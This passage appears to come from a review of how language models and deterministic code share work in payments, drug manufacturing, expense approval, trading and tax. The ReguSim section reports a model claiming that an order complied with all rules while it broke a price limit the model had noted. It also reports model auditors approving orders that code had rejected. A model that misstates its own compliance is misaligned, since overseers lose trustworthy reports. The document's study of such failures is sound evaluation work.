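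Card companies have also launched products. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of its wallet for AI agents in November. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes an American Express system in which cardholders authorise particular agents and software validates the intended purchase. American Express issues the cards and runs the network, which makes it easier to link an agent to a cardholder and to manage disputes. These launches do not show how often agents pay without a person's approval.

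For now, the user completes the final step by default. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard that lets AI services handle checkouts with shops. Its *Checkout Capability* requires the user to complete each checkout by hand in a trusted interface, unless the AP2 extension is supported. AP2's FAQ directs merchants who want to sell through Google's AI Mode and Gemini to UCP, and suggests adding AP2 only for purchases made while the user is absent.

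The card industry is still working out how to share the information needed for this check. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the proposed services would let companies record and retrieve what a consumer authorised, which merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also developing a common way to identify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

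*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so merchants may have to support several at once. In PYMNTS's own research, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

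## How is the line drawn in pharmaceutical research and quality control?

In three pharmaceutical systems published in 2026, a language model interprets a question, a table label or a research goal, and code runs methods that experts wrote in advance. The clearest results favour this division, but they come from synthetic data, and no outcomes from a drug company's live work have been published for any of the three. European regulators have proposed a stricter rule that would keep language models out of critical manufacturing work.

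### Why "how many deviations last week?" has several answers

Drug makers have to record every deviation from an approved procedure or specification. If a cold store warms above its limit overnight, for example, staff log a temperature-excursion deviation and investigate it. Bray, Green and colleagues work at MasterControl, which sells quality-management software to drug and device makers. In *From Question to Evidence* (2026), they consider a simple question about deviation records: how many approved temperature-excursion deviations occurred last week?

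Suppose the answer is 17. That number depends on at least four choices:

| Choice | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| What "last week" means | The previous calendar week | The last seven days |
| What counts as a temperature excursion | Records filed under that category | Records whose text describes something similar |
| What to count | Each deviation once | Each observation, so one deviation may count three times |
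| Whether to include voided records | Yes | No |

Two options for each choice make 16 possible queries, and a database would run any of them without an error. Counting observations is probably a mistake, but both readings of "last week" are reasonable. The company has to pick one and keep to it, or it can't compare one report with the next.

In MasterControl's design, the model turns the question into a structured request that uses the company's own definitions. Code then matches the request to a program that engineers and quality experts have already written and tested. If no program fits, the system asks for clarification or rejects the question:

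```
policy(request) = (program, values)   or   clarify / reject
```

The values are details such as a site or a date range. For the question about deviations, the program might run these steps:

```
keep records from the approved population
-> keep those from the previous calendar week
-> keep those that meet the temperature-excursion definition
-> count distinct deviation numbers
-> return the count and the records behind it
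```

The model never writes a query or chooses a program.

Programs in this design combine eight kinds of operation, such as filtering, joining tables, counting and ranking. Bray and colleagues prove that the operations for filtering, reshaping and joining tables can together express any question in first-order logic about a finite database. First-order logic covers questions built from "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". To find sites with no deviations, for example, a program takes the list of all sites and removes those with a deviation. Counting needs a separate operation, because this logic can select existing records but cannot produce a new number. The proof shows that a small set of operations can answer a wide range of questions, but a company's catalogue will still contain only the programs that somebody has written.

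They also prove that the same request always gives the same answer and evidence if the data, definitions and software versions do not change. This guarantee applies only after the model has interpreted the question, so it does not cover errors such as misreading "last week". The system returns the definition and supporting records with the number, so the user has a chance to notice such an error.

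### What happened in 440 runs

Bray and colleagues tested the design on eleven tasks using synthetic manufacturing records, including counts, rankings with ties, and searches for missing records. They compared it with three agents that inspected the data and wrote their own database queries. Each agent ran on a different 8-billion-parameter model and could make up to eight tool calls. The design used one of those models, Qwen3-8B, only to interpret questions.

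Every system attempted each task five times with an ordinary question and five times with a fixed request that stated the intended meaning. The divided system used no language model for the fixed requests.

The researchers then ran each finished query on the original data and on four altered versions with complications such as empty periods and tied scores. A run counted as exact only if the value, the meaning, the supporting records and the stated role of each piece of evidence were right on all five versions.

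| System | Ordinary question: returned a result | Ordinary question: exact | Fixed request: returned a result | Fixed request: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3-8B | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Agent with Ministral-3-8B | 10 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 5 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Agent with Granite-4.1-8B | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Divided system | 55 of 55 | 55 of 55 | 55 of 55 | 55 of 55 |

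The divided system was exact in all 110 of its runs, while the agents were exact in none of their 330. On ordinary questions, the divided system averaged 0.2 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for the agent that used the same model.

The perfect score is limited evidence of how the system would perform in real use. Half of the 110 runs used no language model, so they show only that the approved programs were correct. The other half tested the model's interpretation of just eleven questions, each asked five times at temperature zero. Every question also had a matching approved program. Real users will ask some questions that don't, and Bray and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how often would require a representative sample of real use.

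The strict scoring rule explains little of the agents' failure. Only five of their 330 runs produced the right number even on the original data, all by the Ministral agent on the simplest counting task. In those runs, it found the right 17 records but gave the evidence the wrong role, and its query returned nothing instead of zero when there were no records to count.

Most of the other runs never produced a final query. Of the 330, 220 ended in a rejection and 55 ran out of tool calls. Bray and colleagues do not explain what triggered the rejections, so some may have occurred because the procedure is hard for small models to follow. They accept that a larger model, different prompts or a bigger budget might improve the results.

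The experiment would have been more informative if it had included an agent built on a leading commercial model and an agent that could call the approved programs as tools. The second comparison would have separated the benefit of having tested programs from the benefit of letting code choose between them. MasterControl also has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is good evidence that small models should not invent their own methods for routine reports, but it does not show how a much stronger agent would perform.

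### PROVE and the tables from a clinical trial

A clinical trial produces a large set of tables, figures and listings, and the same patients appear in many of them. A second programmer usually recreates the results and reviewers read the tables, but mistakes can still get through. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) cite published corrections to briefing documents for the FDA's cancer drug advisers. They work at the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, but write in their own names and do not report that either company uses their system, PROVE.

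PROVE extracts each number from the trial's documents and records what it measures, which patients it covers and where it came from. Code then checks the numbers against each other. If a table reports nausea in 30 of 120 patients, code calculates 100 × 30 / 120 and checks that the table shows 25%. A language model can help identify what a row means, but it does not do the calculation.

Rules enter PROVE in three ways:

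| Kind of rule | Example | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in check | Percentages match their counts, and related tables agree | Code |
| Rule that the trial's sponsor adds from a template | The count for a subcategory cannot exceed the count for its parent category | Code, using an existing check |
| Rule in ordinary language | Footnotes about disease progression follow the analysis plan | Code or a human reviewer, after a model finds the relevant passage and proposes items to review |

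Rules written in ordinary language are the hardest to assign to either the model or code. A model can find the right section of the analysis plan, but deciding whether a footnote complies with it may require semantic judgment, and PROVE does not leave that decision to the model alone.

Lu and colleagues generated ten synthetic sets of documents for a lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in a copy of each. They tested four versions of PROVE that used the same numerical checks but matched table labels to those checks in different ways. When the labels used the expected wording, all four versions found every error and raised no false alarms. The results changed when the researchers reworded the labels:

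| How the reviewer or software recognised reworded labels | Planted errors found (%) | Reported findings that were planted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 52.7 | 98.6 |
| Similar spelling | 58.8 | 98.8 |
| Embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) | 52.7 | 98.6 |
| Language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 99.3 | 100 |
| Human reviewers | 46.7 | 52.6 |

The model's advantage came entirely from recognising labels, since every version used the same arithmetic. With exact matching, the code often failed to match a renamed row to the check it needed, so the check never ran. This failure is easy to miss because a report with no findings looks the same whether the numbers passed or were never checked. A system like PROVE would be safer if it also listed every row it could not match.

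The 99.3% figure applies only to errors that PROVE has rules for, because Lu and colleagues drew the planted errors from those same rules. It does not predict how many errors PROVE would find in a real trial. The human figures are a weak baseline. Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one set of documents for at least 15 minutes and were encouraged to continue for up to an hour. This is a much less thorough check than the full independent programming that companies normally use.

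### Mozi and the search for new drugs

A quality report uses a method that the company already knows, but drug discovery often involves searching for a method. Bray and colleagues accept that an agent should plan its own steps when finding the method is the task. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents some of this freedom but uses code to restrict their tools and fix the order of steps in longer projects.

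In Mozi, a supervising agent divides a request into steps and gives them to worker agents. Code limits each worker to the tools for its role. A worker that searches the literature cannot start docking, a compute-intensive simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein, because docking is not on its list of tools.

For a full discovery project, Mozi follows fixed workflows through four stages:

1. It chooses a protein that plays a part in the disease and prepares a model of its structure.
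2. It searches for molecules that might bind to the protein.
3. It creates variants of the best molecules and removes those with predicted safety problems.
4. It improves the remaining molecules and ranks them.

Code checks the data between steps and, for instance, repairs gaps in a protein structure before docking. The workflow also pauses at important decisions so that a scientist can approve a result, correct it or return to an earlier stage.

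Within these stages, models still make scientific judgments. One ranks the possible target proteins, and another writes the final assessment of the candidate molecules. File-format checks would not detect a well-prepared structure of the wrong protein, and every later calculation would be wasted. The pause for a scientist is the main protection against that mistake.

Cao and colleagues compared Mozi with another biomedical agent, Biomni, on 88 tasks:

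| System and model | Multiple-choice questions correct | Classification tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni with Qwen3-30B | 1 of 26 | 23 of 54 |
| Mozi with Qwen3-30B | 2 of 26 | 25 of 54 |
| Biomni with Qwen3-235B | 4 of 26 | 20 of 54 |
| Mozi with Qwen3-235B | 6 of 26 | 33 of 54 |

The remaining eight tasks required numerical predictions, and Mozi's errors were smaller with both models. The only large difference was in classification with the bigger model. The two systems differ in their tools and prompts as well as their controls, and Cao and colleagues did not test Mozi with its workflows switched off. The scores therefore don't show how much the fixed workflows contributed.

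On 28 drug-discovery questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, Mozi did best with DeepSeek-V3.2, getting six right. It got four right with Qwen3-30B. Biomni got five right with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three with Qwen3-30B.

In three longer demonstrations, Mozi started from a disease (Crohn's, Parkinson's or sepsis) and produced candidate molecules in 35 to 49 minutes. In the Parkinson's run, a scientist overrode the software's choice of where a drug should bind, and Mozi then screened 377,760 compounds. In the sepsis run, some docking calculations crashed, and the workflow skipped the affected molecules, lowered their ranking and continued without a restart.

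All of these results are computer predictions, and nobody made the molecules or tested them in a laboratory. The abstract presents Mozi's safeguards as completely mitigating the build-up of errors, but Cao and colleagues report in their discussion of limitations that agents sometimes repeat a failed tool call or invent parameters, and that identical requests can still lead to different decisions.

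### What drug companies have reported

*RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes a pharmaceutical compliance assistant at Roche that searches the company's regulatory documents and uses a language model to answer staff questions. Code manages access and selects passages for the model to read. The model interprets the rules, and code does not check whether a proposed action complies with them.

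The researchers tested RegGuard on 967 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from Roche's documents. When RegGuard was given 15 passages to read, those passages supported about 93% of the factual statements in its answers, compared with 85% under a simpler search method. The questions may not closely resemble real work, because two compliance officers who reviewed a sample rated their relevance to actual compliance needs at an average of 2.89 out of 5.

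RegGuard costs an estimated $180 to $200 a month to run. Yang and colleagues calculate that it would pay for itself if it saved staff 20 to 40 hours a month, but they did not measure whether it saved time. Their results cover the quality of its answers and do not show whether Roche made fewer compliance mistakes.

A less detailed account describes what can go wrong even when a person approves every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari recalls a European drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations. Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a "high" rating.

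The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". Without them, it gave lower ratings, even to some deviations that deserved a high one. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. Code could enforce that requirement with a list check, `site in assessed_sites`, but the risk rating would still depend on a semantic judgment. Bhandari does not name the company or say how many ratings were wrong, so the case does not show how common the problem is.

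### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicines manufacturing

Drug factories must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch is safe and meets its specification. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, have drafted an addition to these rules for AI. PIC/S's draft, *Annex 22*, covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

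The draft permits a trained model in such work only if it is deterministic and static (it does not learn during use). This line differs from the one between language models and ordinary code. An image classifier that rejects cracked tablets could qualify, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand.

The draft concludes that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical work, it makes qualified staff responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

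The draft excludes these models because their output varies. That is a weak reason for a permanent ban, because Suzuki's medical-device tests produced identical output every time with the right settings. But repeatability alone would not be enough, because the draft also requires companies to test a permitted model on independent data that represents the full range of inputs, and to show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. Such a test would be hard to design for a system that accepts any question in ordinary language.

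Suppose a manager uses MasterControl's system to count temperature excursions and relies on that count to decide whether to release a batch. The draft's plain wording would probably exclude the language model, because a misread question could affect product quality even if code did the counting. The company could instead have the manager choose the dates and definitions from a menu. The same approved program could then run without a language model, as it did in the fixed-request runs.

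The draft also allows companies to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. They must then define that person's responsibility and monitor their performance, and they may have to review every output. Relying on this arrangement is risky, since the deviation tool's reviewers saw every rating and still missed the pattern.

None of this is in force yet. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, and Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, asked regulators to allow probabilistic models in critical work under set conditions instead of excluding them.

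The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the exclusion. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop in June and July 2026, the agency invited experts to explain whether guardrails could make language models acceptable, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting that June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The outcome will also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers exporting to the EU have to meet its GMP rules wherever they operate (PharmTech, 2026).

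### What the FDA requires

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to justify each model for a particular use. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a seven-step process in which the company first defines the question the model will help to answer and the context in which it will be used. The company then plans and carries out an assessment of whether the model is credible enough for that purpose. The guidance applies to models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A system like PROVE might fall within it, while Mozi's search for candidate molecules comes much earlier in drug development.

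The US government still listed FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) as a draft in mid-2026, and guidance of this kind is not legally binding. The FDA and EMA have also agreed on ten general principles for AI in drug development, which favour a risk-based approach, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Guidance 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA's plans for the year included guidance on AI in manufacturing, so more specific advice may follow.

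Existing manufacturing law applies whatever software a company uses. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), the letter was the agency's first with a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI.

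Purolea had also distributed drugs without first showing that its manufacturing process reliably produced what it should, a step called process validation. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company replied it had not known validation was legally required because its AI agent never mentioned it. Code could have blocked distribution until an authorised person had approved a validation report, but only if someone at the company had known to write that rule.

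## How is the line drawn in finance?

In finance, the line depends largely on how exact the rule is. US stockbrokers must reject orders above preset limits, and ordinary code can apply those limits. Parts of tax law are exact enough for code to calculate the bill once a language model has translated the taxpayer's circumstances into logic. Company expense policies are vaguer. At Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, a model reads the policy and makes most of the approvals, while code restricts which ones it may make alone.

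### Ramp's expense agent

Someone who reviews expenses has to decide things such as whether a dinner was for business. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* describes an agent that has taken over much of this work. The agent reads the company's written expense policy, the receipt, the employee's note about the purchase and other details, such as who attended and which card paid. It then chooses one of three results:

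- **Approve**, if the expense clearly complies with the policy.
- **Reject**, if the expense clearly breaks it.
- **Needs review**, if the agent is unsure, lacks information, or finds that the policy requires a person.

The agent explains each result and links to the part of the policy it relied on.

Each customer decides when the agent can approve an expense without a person. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, a company might allow this only for expenses under $1,000, or only for certain departments or merchants. Customers can also block vendors and restrict spending categories. Other expenses go through the rest of the company's approval process, and human reviewers can overturn any of the agent's decisions.

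Suppose an employee spends $180 on a meal and writes "dinner with clients, three of us". The policy allows $75 a head for client meals. Code confirms that $180 is under the $1,000 limit and that the restaurant is not on the blocked list. The agent decides that this was a client meal, calculates that it cost $60 a head, and approves it. If the guests were actually the employee's cousins, the expense would still be within the limits and would still be approved.

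### A model that decides within limits

In the kettle refund, the model supplied a few facts and code made the decision. Ramp's agent makes the decision itself, and code determines whether it can take effect without a person's approval. The limits cap the cost of each wrong approval but don't make wrong approvals less likely.

Ramp also gives the agent some rules that code could check. A written policy can include a dollar limit, such as $65 for a certain kind of expense. A conversion service turns foreign currency into dollars, and the agent compares the result with the limit. Ramp advises customers to move most of their rules into the written policy and keep only a few fixed flags, for problems such as duplicate receipts. The agent treats a flag as one piece of evidence that does not override its reading of the policy. Salesforce, by contrast, moved rules out of prompts and into scripts.

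Ramp's choice is easier to defend for expenses than it would be for refunds. Ramp recommends language models for tasks where the value of automation far exceeds the cost of occasional errors. When the agent reads the receipt for a card purchase, the employee has already spent the money, and a reviewer who finds a mistake can ask the employee to repay it. A retailer that wrongly refunds a stranger may never get the money back.

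The case for firm limits is stronger if an agent can also move money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies authority, rather than invented figures, as the biggest risk from finance agents. An agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments could pay a fake supplier with no one else involved. Companies have long prevented this by giving those jobs to different people. Code can apply the same rule to agents with a comparison such as `invoice.approver != vendor.creator`, as long as two agents under the same control don't count as different parties.

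Another weakness of Ramp's design is that the agent and the employees use different versions of the policy. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* explains that the software converts a company's policy into a structured document for the agent. Administrators can edit this document without changing the employee handbook, and employees receive no notice. An employee could therefore follow the handbook and still have an expense rejected.

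### What the 65% figure leaves out

Ramp reports that the agent fully handles more than 65% of Ramp's own expense approvals. This figure measures the agent's share of the work rather than its accuracy, since an agent that approved every expense would handle 100%.

The figure also depends on the settings. Ramp often uses its most permissive option, under which a person reviews an expense only if the agent flags it as suspicious. A customer that requires human review of everything above $50 would probably see a lower share.

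Ramp also reports that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% while maintaining accuracy above 99%, but it does not explain how accuracy was measured. If accuracy means how often human reviewers agree with the agent, a number Ramp's dashboard shows customers, it may not show whether the agent applies the policy correctly. Ramp found that finance teams often approve reasonable expenses that break the policy, so an equally lenient agent would score well on agreement while failing to apply the policy.

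To get around this, Ramp's staff built test sets by working out the correct decision for each expense from the information in the system. An error rate on those test sets, with wrong approvals and wrong rejections counted separately, would be much more informative than the 65%.

### Why Ramp doesn't use confidence scores

Ramp rejects the common practice of escalating to a person whenever a language model reports confidence below a threshold. Its reason is that models tend to report 70–80% confidence in almost every case, and the number can change if someone asks again.

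A rule such as `if confidence < 0.8, escalate` is not fully specifiable, because the confidence score comes from the model. Code would apply the threshold exactly, but the score may mean very little.

Ramp's three results are easier to act on than a score, and Ramp considers them more accurate, though it gives no figures. They still depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. If Ramp's agent is wrong but detects no uncertainty, it will approve the expense, and only the customer's other limits can send that expense to a person. Under AP2, by contrast, code can return an error when it cannot evaluate a constraint.

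### The market access rule

Stock trading had automatic limits long before language models could place orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

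The rule requires controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) mixes conditions that code can test with standards that people have to interpret:

| Subject | What code can test | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital | Whether an order would take the customer or broker over a preset threshold | Which threshold is "appropriate" |
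| Mistaken orders | Whether the price or size is outside a set range | How wide the range should be |
| Duplicate orders | Whether an order matches a recent one | How similar and how recent it must be |
| Restricted trading | Whether this customer is barred from trading this security | Which restrictions apply to the customer |
| Access to the system | Whether the broker has approved this person or account | Whom to approve |

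Suppose a broker gives a customer a $2 million threshold, and the customer has already used $1.7 million. The customer then orders 8,000 shares at $50 each:

```
1,700,000 + (8,000 × 50) = 2,100,000 > 2,000,000   ->   reject
```

Code can do this calculation for every order, whether a person, a conventional trading program or a language model produced it.

Code can't test whether a broker's controls are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, which is the rule's central standard. If a broker set every threshold at $1 trillion, its code could apply them perfectly without protecting anyone. The rule therefore adds duties for people. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, also asks firms whether their controls and written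 procedures are reasonably designed.

The broker must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", much as Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. A limited exception lets a broker assign some regulatory controls to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows more about the person placing the orders, but the first broker remains responsible for the system as a whole.

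### Models that break trading rules they can recite

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models follow trading rules when code checks their orders. In its simulated market, each session starts with $100,000 and lasts ten days, with three decisions a day. A deterministic assessor checks every order against the trader's cash and holdings and the market's rules, and blocks any that fail.

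One version of the market loosely follows China's rules for domestic shares. Traders cannot sell borrowed shares, sell shares on the day they buy them, or trade at a price more than 10% above or below the previous day's close.

In one session, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares when the price rose from $102.30 to $118.10. Its output described this 15.4% rise as far above the 10% limit, but it still tried to sell all 900 shares at that price. Its explanation included the sentence "The order complies with all regulatory constraints." The assessor blocked the sale for breaking the price limit. The order also broke the resale rule, because the trader had bought 100 of the shares that day. The prompt did not mention the same-day purchase, so only the price violation was the model's error.

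Newer models also submitted orders that the assessor had to block:

| Model | Submitted orders that the assessor rejected (%) | Decisions that led to a completed trade (%) | Sessions with no orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9 | 15.6 | 42.5 |
| Claude Fable | 11.5 | 38.0 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9 | 26.2 | 17.2 |

The percentages are averages across combinations of market, goal and trading style. Astra's rejection rate is low partly because it seldom traded, and a session with no orders counts as zero rejections. Some rejected orders broke no market rule and failed only because the trader lacked the cash or shares.

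Missing information does not seem to explain most of the failures. When Luo and colleagues showed the models the full account records, the assessor still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Fable's. Rejections were more common when the models were told to trade aggressively than when they were told to trade conservatively (14.6% against 3.2% for Astra), though the two groups faced different price movements.

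These rates don't predict how often models would break rules in a real market, because the researchers made the price jump or fall by about 15% on two of the ten days to test the price limits.

### Can a model check another model's order?

Luo and colleagues also had four models audit 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had submitted earlier. The assessor had rejected half of them and accepted the other half. Each auditor had to judge whether an order was acceptable, with different information in each of four conditions. A false acceptance means that the auditor approved an order the assessor had rejected:

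| Information given to the auditor | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, rules and order | 11.9% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the trader's explanation | 14.8% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| The same, plus the explanation and an instruction to check the order | 12.9% | 15.7% | 1.6% | 17.0% |
| The same, plus the explanation and the assessor's decision | 0.8% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

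Fable wrongly accepted eight of the 128 orders that should have been rejected when it saw only the account, rules and order. The number rose to 19 when the trader's explanation was added, and fell to two when Fable was told to check explicitly. For the other models, the effects of the explanation and the instruction could not be distinguished from chance.

False rejections, in which an auditor rejected an order that the assessor had accepted, were rare in the first three conditions. Astra made two when given the explanations, Flash made one when told to check, and Fable and Kimi made none. So Fable's improvement did not come from rejecting more orders indiscriminately.

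All the false acceptances involved cash, holdings or borrowing limits. The auditors never accepted an order that the assessor had rejected for breaking the price limit or the same-day resale rule. This may be because checking a borrowing limit requires combining several figures, while checking the price limit requires only two prices.

The assessor can't be wrong in this experiment, because its decisions define the correct answers. That is reasonable for exact rules. It also means the results measure how well a model can replace existing code. Even the best auditor that couldn't see the assessor's decision missed two bad orders, so there is little reason to use a model for these checks when code can do them.

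Flash's result in the last row shows the risk of letting a model treat a fixed check as evidence, as Ramp's agent does with flags. Flash received the assessor's rejections and the reasons for them, but it still approved about one in seven of the rejected orders.

### Market manipulation is harder to write as a rule

The market access rule also requires brokers to send their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The staff look for patterns that a check on a single order could miss, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand.

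Luo and colleagues tested detection of spoofing and four other kinds of manipulation on 900 marked records in synthetic trading data. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the manipulation and raises few false alarms. Kimi scored 70.9%, Fable 70.0%, Flash 62.4% and Astra 60.6%. A set of handwritten rules also scored 70.0%.

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2%. It had learned from 900 labelled examples made by the same data generator, while the language models received none, so its lead might be smaller in a real market. Still, the result shows that a small trained classifier can be a better choice than either a language model or handwritten rules if labelled examples are available.

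The language models also relied on clues that real manipulators would be unlikely to provide. Some accounts had names that hinted at their role. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names and left the trades unchanged, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Translating a tax case into logic

Tax calculations require both interpretation and exact arithmetic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests several ways of dividing the work on 100 invented cases. Each case describes a person's circumstances, and the task is to calculate how much US federal tax they owe. An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

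The cases rely on nine sections of the tax code, which the creators of the test had edited to remove ambiguity. The creators had also translated these sections by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which a solver works out answers from a set of rules and facts. This made it possible to compare three methods:

1. The model reads the law and the case, then calculates the tax.
2. The model translates both the law and the case into Prolog, and the solver calculates the tax.
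3. The model translates only the case, with five similar translated cases as examples. The solver combines its translation with the handwritten version of the law.

For a person who earned $40,000 in wages, the model's translation in the third method might include facts like these, in simplified form:

```
payment(wages).
recipient(wages, alice).
amount(wages, 40000).
```

As with the tourism company's prices, the arithmetic can't correct a mistake by the model, such as writing 4,000 instead of 40,000.

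With either Prolog method, the system refuses to answer if the program fails to produce a valid result within ten seconds. Unlike Ramp's "needs review", this refusal doesn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. However, it doesn't catch programs that run successfully with the wrong facts. The researchers also tried running the model twice and accepting an answer only if both attempts agreed.

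| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 translates only the case | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 translates only the case, and two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 calculates the tax | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
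| GPT-4.1 translates the law and the case | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 translates only the case | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 translates only the case, and two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

Both models did best when people had translated the law in advance. When GPT-5 had to translate the law as well, it gave fewer wrong answers than when it calculated the tax directly, but also fewer right ones, because it refused about a third of the cases.

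Translating the case did not help every model. DeepSeek-R1, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, got 74 cases right by calculating directly and only 40 by translating. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model without that extra reasoning, got 22 right by calculating directly and 78 by translating. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may interfere with the simpler task of copying the examples' format.

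### What a wrong tax bill costs

The cost column comes from a formula that treats different mistakes differently:

```
system refuses to answer                  -> $270
tax too high                              -> the amount of the excess
tax too low by more than $5,000
  and by more than 10% of the true bill   -> 20% of the shortfall
anything else                             -> $0
```

The $270 is an official estimate of what the average American spends on filing taxes, so a system that refused every case would cost $270 per case. The 20% is the US penalty for substantially understating income tax. The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question.

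A more accurate model can still make more expensive mistakes. When the models translated only the case, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, but its errors were larger, so its estimated cost was about 16 times as high. That estimate of $248 is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about $342. In a set of 100 cases, one or two large errors can determine the average.

GPT-5's $15.78 consists mostly of refusals. Five refusals at $270 each add $13.50 per case when spread over 100 cases, leaving only $2.28 for the nine wrong answers. Requiring two attempts to agree removed three wrong answers but added five refusals. The extra refusals account for the entire rise to $29.28, so the formula gave the system no credit for making fewer mistakes. (The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to the agreement check, but its table of results lists that figure for a single attempt.)

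This happens partly because the formula charges nothing for an underpayment of less than $5,000. A real taxpayer who underpaid by $4,000 would still owe the money and might owe interest. A higher charge for small errors would make the agreement check look better.

The test also leaves out much of what makes real tax returns difficult. It uses edited law with the ambiguities removed, and each case already contains the relevant facts. Someone would have to translate far more than nine sections before such a system could prepare ordinary returns. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may calculate tax more accurately without a solver. With a solver, though, an auditor can still inspect the facts and rules behind each answer.

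### What US bank supervisors expect

US banks had guidance on the risks of mathematical models well before they used language models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes good practice for developing, testing and monitoring models, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

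This guidance defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based software without such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank used a language model to read payment requests and ordinary code to enforce fixed limits, both parts could fall outside the guidance.

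The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance is not enforceable, but supervisors can act against illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

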